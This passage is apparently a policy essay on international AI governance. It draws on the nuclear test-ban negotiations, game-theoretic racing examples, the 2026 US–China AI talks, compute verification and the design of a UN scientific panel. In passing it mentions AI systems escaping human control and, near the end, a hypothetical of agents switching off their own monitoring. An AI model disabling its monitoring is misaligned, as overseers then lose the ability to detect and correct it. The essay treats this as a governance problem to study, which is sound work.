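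Some rivals really are aggressive, however. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis pointed out that firmness deters an ambitious state but frightens a nervous one into arming, while concessions reassure the nervous state but embolden the ambitious one. A government that misjudges its rival can therefore make things worse by standing firm or by making concessions.

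### What a rival reveals by accepting a report

In the two-state example, suppose both governments accept that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one state races and 25% if both do. A cautious state, which would gain 10 from racing alone, will hold back if it trusts its rival enough. An ambitious state, which would gain 30, will race whether or not it trusts its rival. Each government knows its own type but not its rival's.

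One government thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival is cautious, below the one-third chance of restraint it needs to stop racing. A panel then publishes its assessment and the rival endorses it. A cautious rival would probably do that, but so would an ambitious one, because endorsing requires no sacrifice and might persuade others to slow down. If cautious states endorse such reports 90% of the time and ambitious ones 80%, the endorsement raises the government's estimate from 25% to about 27%, which is still too low for it to stop racing.

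Private talks have the same weakness. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why two states may fail to share what they know about their strength and resolve, even though war is costly and both should prefer a deal. Each has a reason to misrepresent what it knows to get better terms, so the other discounts what it hears. Silence is no better as evidence, because even a cautious state may keep its laboratories closed. Koremenos and colleagues observed that states are reluctant to disclose vital information that could make them more vulnerable.

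Even if the government learned that its rival was cautious, it would not know whether the rival was keeping an agreement. The rival's leaders could lose office, its armed forces could hide a project from them, or a company could exceed the limit without permission. Perfect monitoring would still not reveal the rival's intentions, because a state can comply fully while it waits for a good moment to leave. A panel's evidence about how AI systems behave does not help with either question. A government needs monitoring to judge its rival's conduct, and it can judge intentions only by seeing the rival do something that an ambitious state would avoid.

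### Reassurance that costs something

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argues that rivals come to trust each other through costly signals. Small gestures are easy to fake, while very large ones would leave an honest state exposed if its rival turned out to be hostile.

Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. The move did more to change Western opinion than decades of Soviet declarations about peace.

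A large sacrifice does not by itself make a gesture convincing, as the two-state example shows. Without trust, both states race and each gets −25. If a gesture persuaded the rival to hold back, a cautious state would hold back too and get 0, a gain of 25. An ambitious state would race alone and get +10, a gain of 35, so it would sacrifice more to win its rival's trust than a cautious state would.

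The gesture therefore has to hurt a state that later races. Suppose a state lets its rival seal some of its chips, and loses 5 if it keeps its word or 40 if it races without them. The cautious state accepts the loss of 5. An ambitious state that accepted the seals and then raced alone would end up at −30, so it would also do better to keep its word and lose 5. The rival would be safe without learning which kind of state it faced. But it would need a way to check that the seals were intact, so this kind of reassurance also depends on monitoring.

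### The nuclear test ban and the number of inspections

In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to decide whether states could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. This Conference of Experts agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which would have a good chance of detecting explosions as small as one kiloton in the lower atmosphere. Underground explosions were harder to identify because they resemble earthquakes. The experts expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, equivalent to explosions of about five kilotons, to be indistinguishable from tests on their instruments. Inspectors would have to visit those sites.

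Treaty negotiations opened that October, but the technical agreement soon weakened. New American underground tests produced fainter signals than expected, and in January 1959 the United States announced that the Geneva system would be less capable than the experts had thought. American physicists then calculated that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge cavity. Soviet delegates suspected a pretext for abandoning the deal. Some of the Americans who promoted the findings did oppose a ban, but later experiments confirmed that muffling works, though less well than the first calculations suggested.

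In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a fixed yearly quota of inspections. The two sides then argued about how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory.

| Period | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 20 a year, later 12 to 20 | 3, then none |
| 1962 | 8 to 10 | None, then 2 to 3 in December |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |

Better seismology explains much of the fall in the Western figure. Researchers found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes than the Americans had assumed, which left fewer events to investigate. The Soviet offer of two or three inspections had no such basis. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made it as a political concession and regarded any more inspections as a cover for spying. He also had a 'missile gap' to hide, since his country had far fewer long-range missiles than it had led others to believe.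 The Americans were suspicious too, because in September 1961 the Soviet Union had ended an informal pause in testing with a large series of explosions that must have taken months to prepare.

Suppose the instruments left 50 unexplained events a year and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 28% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections, and a 55% chance with seven. Seismologists could provide the number of unexplained events and a statistician could calculate the probabilities, but neither could say whether a 28% chance of exposure would deter the Kremlin, or how many military secrets a visit would reveal.

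Seismology was therefore a large part of the quarrel in 1959, but the gap between three and seven inspections was mostly distrust. Closing it might not have been enough, since the two sides had not agreed on how large an area each team could search or who would be on the team. Seismology and distrust are hard to separate completely, because instruments that identified every event would have made inspections unnecessary, however little the governments trusted each other.

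In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a partial ban on nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal and continued for decades.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists had more success when they prepared a monitoring system long before governments were ready to use it. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. The group tested its designs in large international trials in 1984 and 1991, and began a third in 1995.

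When negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in 1994, diplomats could build on a monitoring system that had already operated. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations, 170 of them seismic, and the group's last trial served as a prototype for the network. The treaty also avoids the old argument over inspection quotas. A member that suspects a test can request an inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council approve.

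The treaty became politically possible because the Cold War had ended and Moscow and Washington had both stopped testing by 1992, not because of the group's work. The experts probably saved time, though. If governments had waited until 1994 to start the technical work, the opportunity might have passed. Even so, the treaty has never taken effect, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The US Senate voted against it in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests.

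### What Washington and Beijing say about each other

American and Chinese officials tried in autumn 2026 to limit misunderstandings about AI, while each country continued to prepare against the other. Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two countries held the first session of their new dialogue in September as part of trade talks. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the United States proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the proposal. By the end of September, both governments had announced a communication channel for incidents and another round of talks in November.

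In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. There was no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

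On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, for the third time that year. Xiong (2026) reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

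China's public statements are milder, but they also present its aims as benign. Asked in September whether talks with Washington could serve as a framework for global AI governance, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China acts responsibly and wants the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

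These statements, like much of the two countries' conduct, fit a cautious state about as well as an ambitious one. Bessent noted that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips that Washington still lets them buy, because they were trying to build their own. Both a country planning to win a race and one that feared a sudden cut-off would do this. Chinese officials can read the American chip controls as a defence against a military rival or as an attempt to keep China behind for good.

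Military plans add to the suspicion. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, citing the size of China's forces. In its 2019 defence white paper, China had described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon and accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority. Each government can cite the other's programme as a reason for its own, much as Jervis would expect.

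The Shenzhen meeting may have produced a limit on such uses. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xiong's account, which comes from Chinese state media, mentions human control in general but no military agreement. Even if both presidents understood the promise in the same way, neither could easily check whether the other was keeping it, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update could add or remove the approval step.

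### Autonomous weapons

For 13 years, governments have been discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human control under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By September 2026, the convention's 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use, the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) reported. The expert group behind this text adopted its report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, it could do so partly because it had agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the rules would be binding.

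Countries took up that question at a conference in Geneva in November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). On 21 November, the parties agreed to draw up rules within two years but did not decide whether they would be legally binding.

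The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) put much of the blame on Russia, which it described as wanting, like the United States, more freedom to develop such weapons. It is hard to tell how much of this is fear that others would cheat and how much is a desire for the weapons. A government that wanted them for its own wars would resist a ban even if it could monitor every rival perfectly. Either way, a shared definition did not settle whether states would accept binding limits.

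### Checking limits on AI training

Researchers who study verification mostly start with computing power, because ideas are much easier to hide than large numbers of specialised chips. Scholefield and colleagues note that the supply chain for these chips crosses borders, so checking an agreement would probably require international cooperation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates two tasks that resemble those of nuclear inspectors. One is to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners say, and the other is to confirm that nobody is hiding undeclared ones. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Some rely on the chips themselves or on monitoring devices attached to them. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance without the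 rest, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that most of the hardware methods best suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative, while those governments could use today would do little to verify compliance. It also warns that smaller models can be dangerous, so a limit on training computation would need constant adjustment. Limits on research would be even harder to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but concedes that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

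Technical feasibility is also only part of the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of hardware methods, sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. In 1963 the remaining objections to inspections were mostly about sovereignty and spying, and the same objections would probably arise over AI inspections. An inspector who looks closely enough at a training run to check it might also learn how to copy it. Chip-based checks that reveal only whether the owner has followed the agreed rules could reduce the fear of copying, provided each side trusted the chips.

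An AI treaty would also need an estimate of how large a secret training run could be before inspectors would probably notice it, similar to the experts' five-kiloton figure for nuclear tests. This would give governments a shared number to discuss, though they could still argue about whether it was good enough, as they did over nuclear tests.

### Would a shared fear be enough?

Perhaps these doubts about rivals don't matter if AI itself threatens both sides. A system that escaped human control would endanger an ambitious government as much as a cautious one, so both should want to prevent that, whatever they think of each other. The two-state example supports this argument if the danger is great enough, because even the ambitious state would then hold back, whatever its rival did. Neither state would need to trust the other, as long as it knew the other accepted the figures.

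But this works only if each government fears its own AI as well as its rival's. Suppose each is confident that its own engineers can keep control, and expects a 20% chance of catastrophe only if the other side races. A cautious state whose rival holds back gets +10 from racing and 0 from restraint. If its rival races, it gets −20 from racing and −30 from restraint. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race, although both are afraid of losing control of AI. Bessent's argument that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models has a similar structure, though he was talking about cyberattacks. Evidence that safeguards fail in every country's laboratories could weaken governments' confidence in their own engineers, which is a good reason for an assessment to cover all of them.

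The two presidents do not yet share the fear. Trump has dismissed it, while Xi has taken a more measured tone, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The argument has therefore not had a fair test on AI.

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and badly frightened both leaders. Within a year they had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty and set up a hotline between their capitals. Yet their fear did not settle the dispute over whether a comprehensive test ban should allow three on-site inspections a year or seven. The agreements they did reach did not depend on trust, because each side could detect atmospheric tests for itself and neither stood to gain from an accidental war.

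The US–Chinese channel for AI incidents resembles the hotline, and hostile governments can both have good reason to use it. But it requires more disclosure. A leader could use the hotline without revealing anything about how the country's weapons worked, but a useful warning about an AI system has to describe what the system did, which reveals what its owner can build.

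## How a panel could ease the other obstacles indirectly

The best case for a scientific panel rests on its indirect effects. Even where scientific disagreement isn't what blocks agreement, an assessment might change how a government sees its own interests, strengthen its critics at home or make a rival easier to deal with. For example, an incident channel between Washington and Beijing works only if both governments mean the same thing by an incident. A panel could supply that definition, though it can't tell either government whether to trust the other.

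### What makes an assessment influential

In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues studied how scientific assessments affect the politics of global environmental problems. They concluded that an assessment changes people's thinking or behaviour only if those people find it salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible (based on science they think is sound) and legitimate (produced by a process they consider fair to them).

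The same report can therefore succeed with one audience and fail with another. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues studied how institutions serve several audiences at once, in cases that included North Atlantic fisheries and El Niño forecasts in southern Africa. They found that the three qualities sometimes support and sometimes undermine one another. For example, letting governments edit a text may make it more legitimate to officials and less credible to scientists.

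The interests of a forecast's different audiences can conflict, as they did in Zimbabwe in 1997. Forecasters warned that a strong El Niño would probably bring drought. Lenders cut credit to farmers, many farmers planted less, and rainfall then turned out close to normal. The forecast was useful to the lenders, but the farmers who planted less harvested less than they could have and had good reason to distrust the next forecast.

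The UN panel's main problem with the United States is legitimacy. The US government objected to the UN's authority and to how it chose the experts, and better evidence would not resolve either objection. Many developing countries accept the UN's authority but want practical help, so the panel has to do more to make its work salient to them.

### Showing governments what they stand to lose

A government can misjudge its own interests, and an assessment can correct the mistake by showing how a danger affects the country's own people. The clearest case among military rivals is radioactive fallout. In 1955 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR). Its reports of 1958 and 1962 showed that fallout from nuclear tests was reaching people all over the world, including those in the countries that carried out the tests. When President Kennedy presented the partial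 test ban on television in July 1963, he spoke of children with bone cancer and leukaemia. The treaty also depended on the fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis and on a way to detect violations, so the committee deserves only part of the credit.

In the two-state example, a panel could lead states to hold back even if nobody revised the probability of disaster. The lowest estimate puts the risk at 5% if one state races and 10% if both do. At that risk, each state races because it would gain 10 and expects to lose 100 in a catastrophe. If a state learned that it would lose 250 instead, racing alone would be worth −2.5, and it would do better to hold back. It would also hold back if its rival raced, because restraint would then be worth −22.5 and racing −25.

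But the AI panels would struggle to show each country how exposed it is to AI's effects. Scientists could measure fallout in milk anywhere, whereas the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Studies of AI's effect on jobs disagree even in those settings, so officials in Kenya or Indonesia can't use them to work out their own countries' exposure.

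Learning about a threat can also make a government less willing to limit its own AI development. If officials discover that AI could break into their power grid, they may decide they need stronger AI of their own to defend it.

### Strengthening supporters of restraint at home

Campaigners can also use evidence of harm to put pressure on their own government. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them. Their first results, published in 1961, helped the movement against nuclear testing. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Andrei Sakharov also warned of the deaths that testing would cause, but he had no public movement behind him. Nikita Khrushchev rebuked him in 1961 for meddling in politics.

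A similar imbalance would make an AI agreement harder to reach. Public pressure might make a democratic government more willing to sign, but it might still doubt that a rival faced the same pressure. Opponents of limits are also powerful at home. Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

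A movement may also fade once it has removed the harm that people can see. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the partial ban than before it, but the later tests were all underground and the public paid much less attention to them. Evidence about AI fraud or fake sexual images could likewise lead to strict laws on those harms without building support for limits on the most capable systems.

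### Definitions that negotiators can use

Nuclear inspectors use figures supplied by experts. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much. Critics argue that a skilled team could build one with less, but the figures still give every government the same idea of what inspectors are looking for.

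AI is starting to develop a shared vocabulary but has few agreed numbers. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". A treaty could use that definition, but diplomats would still have to decide how often an agent may ignore a command before control counts as unreliable. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) comes closer to working rules. Its companion report on AI agents lists ten principles, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), a traceable identity and the ability to interrupt the agent.

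Thresholds are harder to agree on. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI safety, and 16 developers made their own commitments. Jackson and colleagues point out that these commitments, like the EU's AI Act, call for risk assessments but mostly don't define the methods. Developers therefore set their own limits, without a standard test or outside verification.

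Ho and colleagues suggested that an AI commission begin with a common conceptual framework, as the biodiversity panel IPBES did, so that researchers could combine separate strands of work. This would help negotiators understand one another, but they would still argue over where to set a limit because each choice would burden some countries more than others.

### Contact between scientists from rival states

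American and Soviet scientists met regularly from 1957 at the Pugwash conferences. In the mid-1960s the Americans argued there that missile defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on defences in 1967, but his government signed a treaty limiting them in 1972. Soviet scientists who had come to accept the argument probably helped to change official opinion, though the defences were also expensive and unreliable.

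In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement with an American environmental group. Moscow had long regarded such access as a cover for spying, so by allowing it, Moscow gave other governments some evidence of its intentions as well as seismic data. A comprehensive test ban still took another ten years.

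The scientists in these cases worked on the weapons or monitoring methods in dispute, and some had access to political leaders. The UN panel's American, Chinese and Russian members can't study military AI together, and they worked on the first report mostly online. Their contacts could still help in a crisis, when officials need to know whom to call on the other side.

Larger meetings would reach more of the people who build AI. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, take the lead in forming scientific consensus on AI policy. The conference could bring together far more American and Chinese researchers than a panel of 40, although visa problems keep some away. But most of these researchers do not advise governments, and those who work for leading companies can't discuss their employers' secrets.

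### Expertise for governments that lack it

The ozone fund paid for new equipment and for ozone offices in more than 140 developing countries, where staff collected data, controlled imports and organised training for technicians. Developing countries later met most of their deadlines for phasing out CFCs. The offices probably helped, as did the money for equipment and the substitutes for CFCs.

Many governments need similar help with AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Officials who can't evaluate an assessment have to take it on trust. If a panel taught them to test models in their own languages, they could check some of its findings and take a larger part in writing the rules.

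The UN panel's 40 members could not do this alone, since they have other jobs and a report to write each year. Better-informed governments may also bargain harder, because an official who can calculate what a testing rule would cost local developers has a new reason to oppose it. More expertise would do little to resolve the dispute between the United States and China, since both have plenty of it.

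### Changing the panel's design

A panel could also take on other tasks or let in different members. Each change addresses a particular obstacle and has a price.

| Change | Obstacle it targets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the cost of remedies | Distribution, and opposition at home | Independence, because companies hold much of the data |
| Have governments approve summaries | Governments' refusal to accept findings | Speed, and some independence |
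| Admit only the leading AI states | Doubts about rivals' intentions and conduct | Membership, and acceptance elsewhere |
| Obtain unpublished test results | Scientific uncertainty, and some hidden conduct | Independence from companies, and equal access for members |
| Link the panel to a fund | Distribution | Independence, because findings would affect payments |
| Link the panel to a monitoring body | Enforcement and hidden conduct | Independence, and probably membership |

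Estimating the cost of remedies is the most promising of these changes. The ozone technology panels did this for CFCs, and an AI panel could estimate what independent testing or a three-month delay would cost a developer. It could stay neutral on policy by estimating the costs of several options. But it would have little research to review, because the real effects of most governance measures are untested. Many of the ozone experts' employers also stood to gain from finding a substitute for CFCs, whereas an AI developer has no substitute for its best model and may have reason to exaggerate the cost of every limit.

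*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposed two reports. The UN would write one jointly with governments, as the IPCC does, while independent scientists would publish a narrower one each year through another body. The UN instead chose a panel led by scientists. The paper had warned that such a panel could dilute the findings on risk without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings.

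Government approval would be very slow for a subject like AI. Even if the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling only every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold over a six-year cycle. The trend may not last that long, but a summary that took years to negotiate would mostly describe systems that nobody used any more. Pouget and colleagues also note that some people accuse the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

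Other panels use milder forms of approval. Governments scrutinise IPBES summaries in less detail than the IPCC's, and its assessments take about three years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At UNSCEAR, governments supply data and review drafts but don't approve them, and the General Assembly acknowledges the reports in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues thought the UNSCEAR model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. Still, the General Assembly could easily acknowledge the present UN panel's reports in the same way. Governments could also approve a single page of definitions and leave the rest to the scientists.

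A body limited to the leading AI states would be quicker and could discuss more sensitive evidence. Ho and colleagues thought urgent risks might need such a group at first, but warned that bringing in other countries later could be harder. The group would have to include both the United States and China, which rules out some obvious hosts. Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for their independent report.

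| Possible host | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Technical expertise and contact with companies | Small group of friendly, mostly wealthy countries |
| OECD | Long record of yearly technical reports | China is not a member |
| International Science Council | Independence and worldwide reach | Often depends on funding for each project |

The new US–Chinese dialogue on AI could instead appoint a joint technical group. That would cost little, but the countries left out would have no particular reason to accept its findings.

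For unpublished data, Pouget and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that would collect information from companies and remove sensitive details before sharing it. One model is the system that has let American pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. Pooling reports would be valuable for AI because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every new pattern, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes. If ten countries each saw one agent switch off its own monitoring, each might dismiss it as a fluke, but someone with all ten reports would see a pattern.

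Unlike pilots, AI companies are competing for a strategic technology, so a government might forbid its companies to report to a body with members from a rival state. Other governments would also have to trust conclusions they could not check.

Linking a panel to a fund or an inspectorate would give governments much more reason to fight over its findings, because those findings could lead directly to payments or penalties. If the panel's assessment of national needs decided who received money from the proposed Global Fund on AI, every applicant would want to influence it. A finding that led to an inspection would be even more contentious, because it could look like an accusation. The comprehensive test ban treaty deals with this by having its data centre send members measurements and technical analysis, and leaving them to decide whether an explosion was a nuclear test. An AI panel could likewise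 define what inspectors should measure and leave others to decide who had cheated.

### A reason to wait

Research can also help governments postpone a decision. In 1980 the US Congress created a ten-year acid rain research programme that cost more than $500 million. For much of the decade, the Reagan administration put off emission cuts by saying that the science needed more work. But the politics changed, and in 1990 Congress passed strict limits on sulphur emissions before the programme had published its final assessment.

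An AI panel's annual reports could provide such an excuse every year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next annual report for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, and a reluctant government could ask to see it before deciding anything. If the trend continues, the software tasks that AI agents can complete will by then be about three to six times as long as in July 2026.

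Governments may have already used the panel as a substitute for action. During the 2025 negotiations, they kept the panel but dropped plans for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. But the governments that disliked the resolution might have blocked it even without a panel to offer instead.

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite. The major governments that opposed common rules cited sovereignty and economic growth, not a need to wait for the next report. When the preliminary report came out, Secretary-General Guterres used it to argue for urgency, warning that governments and people would have less say the longer AI advanced without shared rules, according to UN News. The ozone and acid rain conventions began with little more than promises to share research, but binding cuts followed within three years for ozone and six for acid rain.

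Delay could become a bigger problem if governments start negotiating real limits. Any side that benefits from waiting would have a reason to demand another report or hold one up, as the dispute over the IPCC's timetable shows. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing on provisional limits that take effect on a fixed date unless the parties vote to change them. A government that wanted more time would then have to persuade the others instead of simply asking for another study.
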